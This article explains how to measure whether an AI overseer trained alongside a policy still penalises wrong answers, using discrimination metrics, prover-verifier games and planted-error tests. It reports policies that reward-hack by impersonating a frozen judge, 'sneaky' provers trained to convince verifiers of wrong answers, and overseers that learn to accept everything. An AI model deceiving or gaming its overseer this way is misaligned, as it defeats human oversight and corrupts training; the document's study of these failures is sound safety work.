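# Measuring whether an overseer trained alongside a policy still constrains it

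## What does it mean for an overseer to constrain a policy?

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and updates its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. Many tasks, such as summarizing a very long document or doing open-ended research, have no answer key or tests, but developers can have a second language model score the output. Research on scalable oversight studies how such supervision can work when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises.

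The policy is the model being trained, and the overseer is the model whose verdict supplies the reward. Papers also call the overseer a judge, a verifier or a critic. Most experiments use a frozen overseer, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. A co-trained overseer changes too, either at every step or in alternating rounds of the same run. Co-training makes the usual training curves hard to interpret, because reward may rise when the policy's answers improve or when the overseer becomes more lenient.

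### The training loop

The policy receives a prompt and samples several answers. The overseer receives the prompt with each answer and either accepts the answer, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the answers with better rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this work, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that a group in which every answer earns the same reward gives no gradient, so the policy learns nothing from it.

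Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems and a frozen overseer. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The overseer, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each answer, and the average vote was the reward. The overseer alone solved about 67% of the validation problems; the policy began slightly below that and soon passed it. The team used an answer key in these runs only for measurement.

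Co-training updates the overseer as well as the policy, so the overseer needs target verdicts to train on. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both policy and overseer, and trains it as an overseer on examples with known labels and on its own confident verdicts on recent answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also gives one model both roles but uses no true labels. It has the model answer each problem many times, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and rewards the overseer for accepting that answer and for rejecting the rarest one. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes adversarial co-training of a separate policy and overseer. Some tasks needed an overseer substantially larger than the policy, so a co-trained overseer is not always the weaker of the two.

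### Counting the verdicts

As a made-up example, suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and someone with the answer key sorts the overseer's verdicts.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The true-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, 720/800 or 0.90. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 60/200 or 0.30. The overseer's discrimination, J, also called Youden's index, is the first rate minus the second, or 0.60. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains that J is 1 for a perfect overseer, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

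Accuracy is a poor substitute for J. An overseer that accepted all 1,000 answers would have a J of zero but would be right 80% of the time, and its accuracy would rise as the policy made fewer mistakes. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the table. It has the same sign as J and is zero when J is, but its size also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers.

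Papers use different names for these rates, which can mislead readers. Pan and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of correct answers that the overseer rejects, the reverse of the usual meaning. In one of their co-trained runs, that share stayed near 5%, while the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%. The true-acceptance rate was therefore about 0.95, the false-acceptance rate fell from 0.78 to about 0.50, and J rose from 0.17 to about 0.45. A reader who assumed the usual meaning of "false positive rate" would put the false-acceptance rate at 0.05.

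Some overseers return a score, and J then depends on the acceptance threshold. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score with no information gives 0.5. For a bare accept-or-reject verdict, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, which is 0.80 for the table above. This relation need not hold for scores. If the threshold lies below all five scores, the overseer accepts everything, so J is zero and the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, even though AUC is still 0.83.

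AUC can also mislead when a verifier is responsible for only one of the requirements for success. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that if AUC is calculated from the policy's fresh outputs and the label for overall success, it can favour the worse of two verifiers as the policy improves.

### What a wrong answer costs

When acceptance pays 1 and rejection pays 0, the expected reward of an answer is simply its probability of acceptance. So:

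expected reward if correct − expected reward if wrong = true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate = J

As a working definition, an overseer constrains a policy to the extent that wrong answers earn less reward than right ones, and J is that gap. In the invented table, a wrong answer loses 0.60 of a possible 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the gap, as Rad and colleagues derive, but does not change its sign or create a gap where J is zero. How low J can fall before training stops helping is a separate question.

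Measured values of J can be surprisingly small. Dash and colleagues tested two frozen verifiers on an instruction-following task where fixed rules supplied the true labels. When asked whether a whole response satisfied its prompt, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 47.7% of the correct responses and 33.8% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.14. When it was asked about one requirement at a time, the rates were 87.3% and 28.3%, a J of 0.59. The two values measure different errors, because the second concerns a single requirement, before the reward averages over the whole checklist. Still, changing the question raised the overseer's J about fourfold without changing its weights.

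J also depends on the set of answers used to measure it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models false acceptance as varying from one wrong answer to the next, and argues that any measurement must use the generator's own errors, since a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Even a frozen overseer may therefore have a different J for the policy at step 1,000 than at step 100.

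Pooling answers across prompts can also mislead. Suppose 90% of answers to an easy prompt are correct and 10% of answers to a hard one are. The overseer accepts 90% of the easy prompt's answers and 10% of the hard prompt's, regardless of their content. With equal numbers of answers to each prompt, the pooled true-acceptance rate is 0.82 and the pooled false-acceptance rate is 0.18, so J, the difference between them, is 0.64, which looks healthy. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the J that matters for this kind of training is the one within prompts, which is zero here.

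### Three ways of losing the constraint

J can shrink because the overseer defers, accepting an answer because the policy gave it, whatever the evidence shows. Something close to this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a policy without a debating opponent. The policy began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted unjustified claims. In further runs with a deliberately weakened judge, its evaluation echoed the policy's reasoning. Reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Since the judge was frozen, the change came entirely from what the policy had learned to write. These results only suggest deference, because the runs did not vary who appeared to have supplied the evidence while holding the evidence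 itself fixed. Careless checking would look much the same. Co-training might also produce deference by changing the overseer itself.

An overseer can also give nearly the same verdict to everything. Dash and colleagues call the accepting version "always-yes collapse". In their shared model, training could increase the reward by making the overseer more permissive, without improving the answers. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, dropped from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They interpret this as always-yes collapse, with measured reward improving as task performance got worse. The opposite happened in a baseline that Pan and colleagues built from two earlier methods, again with one co-trained model in both roles. The overseer ended up rejecting nearly every answer, right or wrong. It caught almost all errors, but J was still close to zero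 because a correct answer earned no more reward than a wrong one. Unlike deference, this kind of failure doesn't depend on whose answer the overseer is judging.

An overseer may also check as carefully as before but fail because the policy's errors have become too hard for it to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had frozen verifiers judge solutions from generators of different strength. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The higher false-acceptance rate caps J at 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every correct solution. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error, since weak generators make obvious contradictions while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. The experiment involved no training, so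 the idea that a single policy's errors would become harder to detect in the same way as it improves is an inference, though a natural one.

The metrics that people watch during a run can improve despite these failures. Mean reward equals the false-acceptance rate plus J times the share of correct answers, or 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.78 in the invented table. Reward can rise under all three failures because each can raise the false-acceptance rate, although blanket rejection lowers reward. An overseer that accepts 95% of everything gives an average reward of 0.95 to a policy that is always wrong. Agreement between overseer and policy can rise because the policy presents every answer as correct, so the overseer agrees whenever it accepts, including when both models make the same mistake. The overseer's loss can fall because it compares verdicts with training targets, and those targets may come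 from the policy's own majority answer, may nearly all have the same label, or may mark as correct the errors that are too hard to detect.

Even with honest targets, a falling loss does not show that the overseer has improved. For example, an overseer might ignore the answers and always report the overall share of correct ones as its confidence. Its cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, is 0.50 when 80% of answers are correct and 0.20 when 95% are. The loss falls by more than half entirely because the policy improved, while J stays at zero.

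### Four measurements

Measuring the constraint requires information that the training loop does not use. The most direct test is to plant an answer that the experimenter knows is wrong and check whether the overseer still rejects it. If the overseer accepts a crude error that it used to catch, its misses can't be explained entirely by the policy's mistakes becoming subtler. A conclusion swap changes the policy's stated answer and keeps the rest of the response as fixed as possible. This tests whether the overseer's verdict depends on the policy's conclusion or would be the same for any conclusion attached to that working.

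Both tests use answers that the experimenter has chosen or altered. To measure how much the policy loses by being wrong on the answers it now gives, the experimenter needs hidden labels, which are ground-truth labels that have not influenced either model's training. With these labels, the experimenter can fill in the four cells of the table and calculate J, but a low J does not identify its cause. To find the cause, the experimenter has to vary the evidence for an answer separately from its apparent source and see which of the two changes the verdict.

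## What happens to overseers that are trained alongside a policy?

An overseer trained in the same run as a policy is usually rewarded for judging the policy's answers correctly. A weak overseer can sometimes judge them more accurately by ignoring its own checks, because once the policy is reliable enough, the policy's track record is better evidence of correctness than anything the overseer can find itself.

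### Why an accurate overseer may accept everything

Suppose the policy's answer is correct with probability a. The overseer runs its own check, which gives the right result with probability c on correct and wrong answers alike, and its mistakes are independent of the policy's. A correct answer then passes the check with probability c, and a wrong one passes with probability 1 − c. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is correct, given the result of the check:

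after a pass: ac / [ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

after a fail: a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c]

An overseer that is rewarded 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one should accept any answer that is more likely to be correct than not. If the policy's accuracy is a and the check's accuracy is c, the overseer should accept an answer that failed the check when a(1 − c) > (1 − a)c, which simplifies to a > c. So if the policy is more accurate than the check, and the check is better than chance, the overseer should accept every answer.

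Suppose the policy gives 1,000 answers, of which a fraction a = 0.95 are correct, and the overseer's check is right with probability c = 0.70. Then 285 of the 950 correct answers fail the check, as do 35 of the 50 wrong ones, so 89% of the 320 failures are correct answers. An overseer that follows its check is right 70% of the time and has a J of 0.40. If it accepts everything instead, it no longer constrains the policy and its J falls to zero, but its accuracy rises to 95%.

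With c held at 0.70, the most accurate rule depends on how good the policy is:

| Policy accuracy (a) | Correct after a pass | Correct after a fail | Most accurate rule | Overseer's accuracy | J |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.10 | Reject everything | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Follow the check | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.44 | Follow the check | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.56 | Accept everything | 0.75 | 0 |
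| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 | Accept everything | 0.95 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the overseer accepts everything because it gives the policy's record more weight than its own evidence, which is a rational form of deference. The same incentive leads it to reject everything when the policy is usually wrong.

When the overseer and the policy make similar mistakes, deferring to the policy becomes the best strategy at a lower level of policy accuracy. Suppose the overseer's check still passes 70% of correct answers but now passes 60% of the policy's wrong answers instead of 30%. A failed check is then weaker evidence of an error, and accepting every answer becomes the most accurate rule once the policy's accuracy, a, exceeds 0.57.

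The overseer's score can keep information that its verdict has lost. At a = 0.95, an honest overseer would report 0.98 after a pass and 0.89 after a fail. The AUC of those scores is 0.70, the same as if the overseer had followed its check. If the score were the reward, a correct answer would earn on average only 0.035 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.40 under the verdicts of an overseer that followed its check. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge that gap, but also any noise in the scores.

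The developer can change the incentive in two simple ways. One is to train the overseer on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which sets a to 0.50 in its training data however good the policy is. The other is to penalize false acceptances more heavily. At a = 0.95 and c = 0.70, the penalty for a false acceptance has to be about eight times the penalty for a false rejection before the overseer does better by following the check. Either remedy would lower the overseer's measured accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 95% to 70%.

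The calculation shows what the reward favours, but a real overseer may behave differently. Training could improve the check, so that c keeps pace with a. An overseer that recognizes easy problems might also defer on those and keep checking the hard ones. How much any of this happens depends heavily on where the overseer's training labels come from.

### Ground-truth labels and adversarial policies

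When developers have an answer key, they can choose the mix of correct and wrong answers that the overseer sees. Prover-verifier games go further and train a policy to supply convincing wrong answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with yes-or-no problems. The verifier (the overseer) earned reward for giving the true answer, and the prover (the policy) earned reward when the verifier said yes, whatever the truth. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the answer is no. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to look there and say no if it found no plus.

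Anil and colleagues took their standard of success from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it to accept every input whose correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can make it accept an input whose correct answer is no. Soundness is demanding because it requires a false-acceptance rate of zero against every possible prover, including those not used in training.

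They also showed that the order of play matters. If the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem, and the prover then responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, the verifier can always fall back on the base rate of the labels, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, there can also be an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither side can establish a protocol alone.

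In the experiments, verifiers trained against these provers learned reliable checks, while verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. The reliable checks still worked when Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and optimized the prover's messages directly to convince it. The tasks were simple and algorithmic, so applying the result to language models is an inference. Still, the cooperative case resembles an overseer that has learned from a policy's mostly correct answers and had little reason to distrust them.

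Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A prompt assigned the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it.

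Each round started by training a verifier, which served as the overseer, from its original weights. The training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the untrained prover and from each earlier round's prover. The team then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it, also from its original weights and on a separate half of the problems. Only the solutions carried over from one round to the next, so any flaw the verifier learned had to come from the data and could not build up in its weights.

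The verifier was trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and was rewarded for scoring the correct one higher. An overseer trained this way gains nothing by accepting everything, or by giving high scores to every answer on an easy problem.

Kirchner and colleagues tracked the verifier's mean score for correct and wrong solutions as the prover trained, which is close to tracking J. They ended a round when the frozen verifier scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to reach that point in later rounds, which is an encouraging sign.

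The two roles shared weights, so interference between them might have caused the slowdown. The team therefore trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers, using three different reward functions. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until round 4. A verifier with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to its verifier can easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

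They also gave each verifier sets of solutions to one problem, half of them correct, and recorded how often the solution it scored highest was correct. With a set of two, this success rate is the AUC within that problem, so a change in the policy's overall accuracy cannot inflate it. The verifiers did better in later rounds. But each one judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, which had been rewarded for being easy to check, so the improvement could have come from either the verifier or the prover.

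Even balanced, honest labels did not guarantee that the verifier learned to check the mathematics. With a different prover reward, which put being correct or incorrect ahead of being convincing, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about correctness.

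In the game, a prover trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one received the true answer and had to argue for a different one. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for being unusually convincing. The verifier restarted from its base weights each round and trained on a mixture of past and present outputs, weighted towards the recent ones.

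The decoupled system solved 56.9% of the test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game solved 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of that difference may also arise because the ordinary prover lacked room to reason before writing its proof. They plot the overseer's average score for each translator's outputs and find that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first. They do not report acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so their results are not enough to calculate J.

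Simpler co-training designs can fail in other ways. *V1* (2026) describes training a solver and a verifier on the same fresh solutions, with the verifier scoring them in pairs. Without a threshold on its reward, the verifier learned to give every solution a safe middling score such as 0.5. Both the score and the verdict then lose their information, which does not happen with the Bayesian overseer. Training the verifier on pairs of two wrong solutions could also lead the solver to produce empty or trivially wrong answers, because those were the easiest to judge, and the verifier would then look accurate while the policy became useless.

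### Labels from the policy's own majority vote

Without an answer key, a training method can treat the policy's most frequent answer as correct, but a policy can give the same wrong answer consistently. Pan and colleagues measured this in an earlier method that trains only the policy, using majority answers. As the policy's outputs became more uniform, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of majority answers that were correct stayed around 70%.

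The paper's own method, CoVerRL, adds the co-trained overseer described in the previous section. The overseer judges several solutions that reach the majority answer, and the method keeps the problem for training only if the overseer accepts more than half of them. With this filter, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 75% to 88% among the problems kept. The filter is circular because the overseer trains only on problems where it already accepts the majority answer. If it started accepting every confident mistake, the filter would remove none of them and the training labels would reward it for continuing to accept them.

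In Pan and colleagues' unbalanced baseline, described earlier, the model came to reject solutions indiscriminately, the opposite of deference. As it did, its final accuracy fell from around 45% to almost nothing. Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data, in which solutions that reach the majority answer tend to look alike while wrong solutions vary a great deal, so the model learned far more about the features of wrong answers. A surplus of examples marked wrong may also have contributed, since it rewards blanket rejection even if every label is right (see the first row of the table above).

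CoVerRL used equal numbers of accept and reject examples and avoided the collapse. The reasoning behind balanced sampling is sound, but CoVerRL also replaced the baseline's reinforcement learning algorithm with GRPO, so the experiment alone can't establish that balancing prevented the collapse.

Pan and colleagues also tested their method without training the overseer. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH500 benchmark, the full method scored 69.0% on first attempts and 71.9% after the model could correct answers it judged wrong. Without overseer training, both figures were 64.6%, so the gain from self-correction disappeared. On the other three benchmarks, that gain fell from between 0.7 and 2.6 points to at most 0.2. They call this freezing the verifier, but because the same model both answered and judged, it is unclear from their description whether they kept a fixed copy for judging or only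 stopped training the shared model to judge.

The reported gains in verification accuracy need careful interpretation, because an overseer that accepts every first attempt would score the same as the policy's own accuracy. The next table compares the reported verification accuracy with that baseline. All figures are percentages for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the comparison assumes that the overseer judged the model's own first attempts.

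| Benchmark | Accept everything, before training | Overseer, before | Accept everything, after training | Overseer, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH500 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 69.0 | 81.2 |
| AMC | 24.6 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 64.4 |
| AIME24 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 48.9 |
| GPQA | 27.5 | 38.7 | 32.9 | 57.9 |

On MATH500, the overseer's accuracy rose by 25.4 points, but an overseer that accepted every answer would have gained 15.5 points just because the policy improved. The remaining gain is still substantial and widened the trained overseer's lead over one that accepts everything from 2.3 to 12.2 points. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the trained overseer was 48.9% accurate, which means it still accepted between 46% and 57% of wrong answers, depending on how many correct ones it accepted.

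The rise in J reported earlier comes from Pan and colleagues' step-by-step plots and does not have this problem. It is good evidence that co-training can improve discrimination, at least for a small model on mathematics problems.

The improvement depended on the overseer reasoning about the solution. When Pan and colleagues removed its extended reasoning, its responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost none within 100 training steps. It ended up stating only whether an answer was correct or wrong, and its accuracy stayed well below that of the reasoning version.

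### Labels from a validator or from people

An outside source of truth can break the circularity without anyone having to label everything. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to find the weakest point in a response. For a biography, the critic picks a fact that is probably false, and for a program, it proposes a test the program will probably fail. An outside validator then checks that single point, using Wikipedia for the biographies. If the validator finds an error, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. The critic decides where to look but cannot approve an answer by itself, so it has little scope for ordinary deference to the policy.

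For programming, Wu and colleagues tracked the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error. With a frozen critic, that share fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while with a co-trained critic it stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's later tests became minor variations on its earlier ones. The policy's score on the HumanEval programming benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one.

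Wu and colleagues call this measure detection precision. Unlike J, it does not include a false-acceptance rate, because it counts only the faults the critic proposed and ignores those it missed. It also tends to fall as the policy makes fewer errors, even if the critic searches just as well. This tendency can't easily explain the gap between the two critics, because the policy facing the co-trained critic ended up better on HumanEval. The result suggests that the co-trained critic remained better at targeting real faults, but the study did not track how well it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

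Their biography results are more mixed. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, 82.5% of facts were correct after training against a frozen critic and 81.7% after training against a co-trained one. Wu and colleagues prefer the co-trained critic because its policy wrote more correct facts, 21.6 per biography compared with 17.8. They think the frozen critic encouraged the policy to say less. Co-training did not help when they replaced the validator's results with random labels. The share of correct facts then fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%.

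When no automatic validator exists, people can label the cases that matter most. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that explains and plans driving decisions. Its system, VeriFine, uses a 2-billion-parameter judge to score an 8-billion-parameter policy. The judge stays fixed during a round of policy training, while a separate evaluator tracks the policy's progress by comparing its outputs with human-written reference explanations. If progress stalls, or the judge's reward and the evaluator's scores diverge, the system sends people cases from the latest policy on which the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent. Their answers guide changes to a larger model's scoring rubric, and the larger model then trains a new compact judge.

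The first-round judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the initial test cases, but at only 0.07 on a later set of challenging ones. After revision, the correlation on the challenging set was 0.74. On these figures, a judge that was never updated would have given almost no useful guidance on the cases that had become important. Some of the drop may reflect selection, if the team picked the challenging cases because the judge handled them badly. A correlation can also be low when the human scores in a set are close together.

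Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people in each round and kept the test labels out of the rubric revisions. Among the designs without an answer key or a validator, this is the best evidence of the overseer's quality. It still isn't J, because a correlation does not show how often the judge would give a bad output a good score. The policy's reasoning score from the separate evaluator rose from 60.6 to 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 over three rounds. The researchers trained each round's policy afresh from the same starting model, so these gains came from better judging and selection of training cases rather than longer training.

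### Labels from the overseer's own judgments

Some methods use no outside information. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has one model write four responses to a prompt and then compare every pair several times. A response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Each judgment earns 1 if it agrees with the resulting overall ranking and −1 if it disagrees, so the method rewards the overseer for being consistent with itself.

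Rewarding a judge for consistency does not ensure that it is accurate. A judge that always preferred the more confident response would agree perfectly with its own ranking. Its judgments would all earn the same reward, and because the method, like GRPO, scores judgments relative to one another, training would not correct the preference. Ou and colleagues found biases of this kind. Without a rule restricting comparisons to responses of similar length, the average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 with the rule. When they stopped swapping the order of the responses, the judge came to prefer whichever one it saw second.

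Ou and colleagues found that training the judge helped the policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, the full method won 59.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, up from 52.4% for the original model. Without the judge's reward, the figure was 54.5%. But they plot only the policy's win rate during training and don't report the judge's accuracy, so we can't tell from the plot whether the judge improved or only became more decisive.

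The shared model of Dash and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a model judges its own answers without such restraints. They argue that a model is most likely to be overconfident when judging the answers it finds easiest to write. Their remedy includes the labelled and replayed examples described earlier, along with a penalty for raising its acceptance rate across the board.

### Updating the overseer or freezing it

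The best argument for co-training is that the policy's errors change, so an overseer fixed at the start may not recognize the mistakes that matter later, as the VeriFine results suggest. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports similar findings for a generator and verifier trained together at test time. Freezing the verifier lowered performance on all five benchmarks, while updating it reduced its total of false positives and false negatives. If that total is a share of all answers, though, it could have fallen partly because the generator improved.

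In these comparisons, changing the overseer also changes the policy it trains, so by the end of a run the frozen and updated overseers are judging different answers. Better benchmark scores therefore show that co-training helped the policy, but not that the updated overseer would be better than the frozen one at rejecting the same wrong answers.

The argument for using a separate, frozen overseer is that the policy can then earn more reward only by changing its outputs, as Dash and colleagues point out. Their shared model could also earn more by judging leniently, which was easier. Even an overseer with separate weights has an incentive to defer to the policy if it is rewarded for accuracy, as derived above. Freezing the overseer prevents it from learning during the run that the policy is usually right.

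A policy can still find the weaknesses of a frozen overseer. The sneaky provers did so within each round, and Kenton and colleagues' policy fooled a frozen judge by impersonating it, which they gave as one reason to train with a debating opponent. A frozen overseer may also have tended to trust confident answers before the run began. But freezing keeps the overseer itself from changing, so any fall in J during the run must come from the answers it judges.

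Retraining the overseer from scratch each round, as Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee do in their games, is a reasonable compromise when reliable labels exist. The new overseer is trained on the policy's recent errors without inheriting the old one's weights, but it would still inherit any bias in the labels. For example, an overseer retrained on the policy's majority answers would learn to accept every mistake the policy makes consistently.

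## Does the overseer still reject wrong answers planted in front of it?

An experimenter can compare frozen and updated overseers by giving every saved version the same planted wrong answers and counting how many each accepts. Most published tests of this kind use frozen judges, so their findings may not apply to an overseer trained alongside a policy.

### Running the test

1. Set aside problems with known answers, and keep them out of both models' training.
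2. Collect wrong answers to these problems, and confirm that each one really is wrong.
3. Collect correct answers to the same problems, with similar length and format.
4. Shuffle the answers and give them one at a time to each saved version of the overseer, using the same prompt, acceptance threshold and number of votes as in training.
5. Report the true-acceptance rate and the false-acceptance rate, each with a confidence interval.

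If an overseer rejects 232 of 290 planted wrong answers, for example, its rejection rate is 80% and its false-acceptance rate is 20%. The 95% Wilson interval for the rejection rate runs from 75% to 84%. This interval is a good choice because it works near 0% and 100%, where the usual plus-or-minus formula fails.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked twelve frozen models to review hardware designs, each of which had a correct version and a buggy one that failed a simulated test. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" version worked as well as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed, so Mahmud removed them.

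Wrong answers written by a language model need checking too. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a setting that accidentally cut one model's wrong answers in Turkish to a few words. One judge then seemed to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English, and a gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. The gap disappeared when Ballı corrected the setting. Reading the answers revealed the fault, which no statistical check had found, and Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers from each source before calculating anything.

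### Why the test needs correct answers

An overseer that rejects everything would catch every planted wrong answer. Some of Mahmud's reviewers came fairly close to doing this. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer of the buggy designs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%), but it rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Haiku rejected only 1.8%. GPT-4.1 would look like the better reviewer on the buggy designs alone, but its J was 0.39 and Haiku's was 0.95.

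The best control is the same answer without the error. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test that added an invented sentence to an agent's replies to customers. One judge flagged half of the altered replies, but it also flagged about a third of the same replies without the sentence, a difference of only 16 percentage points. *EngTrace* (2025) makes this comparison for each item and counts a planted error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and passes the original.

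Controls can contain real errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored reviewers on 150 planted errors and counted a false positive when a reviewer correctly pointed out some other defect. A scoring rule that counts any complaint can also create false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated technical standard. Claude complained about 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but none of its complaints was that the standard was out of date.

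Whether to count such complaints depends on the purpose of the test. For J, any complaint that leads to a rejection counts, because the policy loses the reward whatever the reason. To find out whether the overseer noticed the planted error, the experimenter has to read its explanation. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of Mahmud's buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them.

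### Where the wrong answers come from

The easiest wrong answers to plant are mechanical edits, in which a program changes something in a correct solution. The experimenter knows exactly what is wrong, and a program can confirm that the edit worked. Ballı tested this kind of check on 50 items, deliberately making 20 of the edits fail, and a simple comparison of the texts before and after editing caught all 20 failures.

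An overseer may reject a planted wrong answer because it notices the edit, even if it can't find the kind of mistake a policy makes. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, edited 720 correct mathematical solutions and gave them to three frozen judges. When they changed only the final answer, so that it no longer matched the working, the judge Qwen3.6 accepted 34% of the solutions. When they put the same wrong number everywhere the answer appeared, it accepted 54%. A second judge also accepted more of the consistent version, but the third accepted fewer. A policy's own mistakes usually lead to the answer it states, so tests that plant a mismatched answer may make an overseer look better than it is.

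Mahmud compared mechanical edits with bugs that language models had introduced when writing code. On the same 42 designs, the twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 of the models' bugs and 9 of 504 edits. Mahmud suggests that the edits were easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a model's bug is part of code written to look right.

An experimenter can check how well the planted errors cover a policy's real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes collecting a model's own multiplication mistakes and calculating how likely an error-inserting program was to produce exactly the same ones. The probability was above 15% in 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions and 30% of gemma-3's. This check works for arithmetic, where there are few ways to go wrong, but an exact match is much less likely in an essay or a long piece of code.

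The experimenter can collect wrong answers from an early version of the policy once and reuse them throughout the run. These are natural mistakes, but they are cruder than those of a trained policy, and the frozen verifiers that Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested were much better at catching errors by weak models than errors by strong ones. An overseer could keep rejecting the planted answers while accepting most of the current policy's mistakes.

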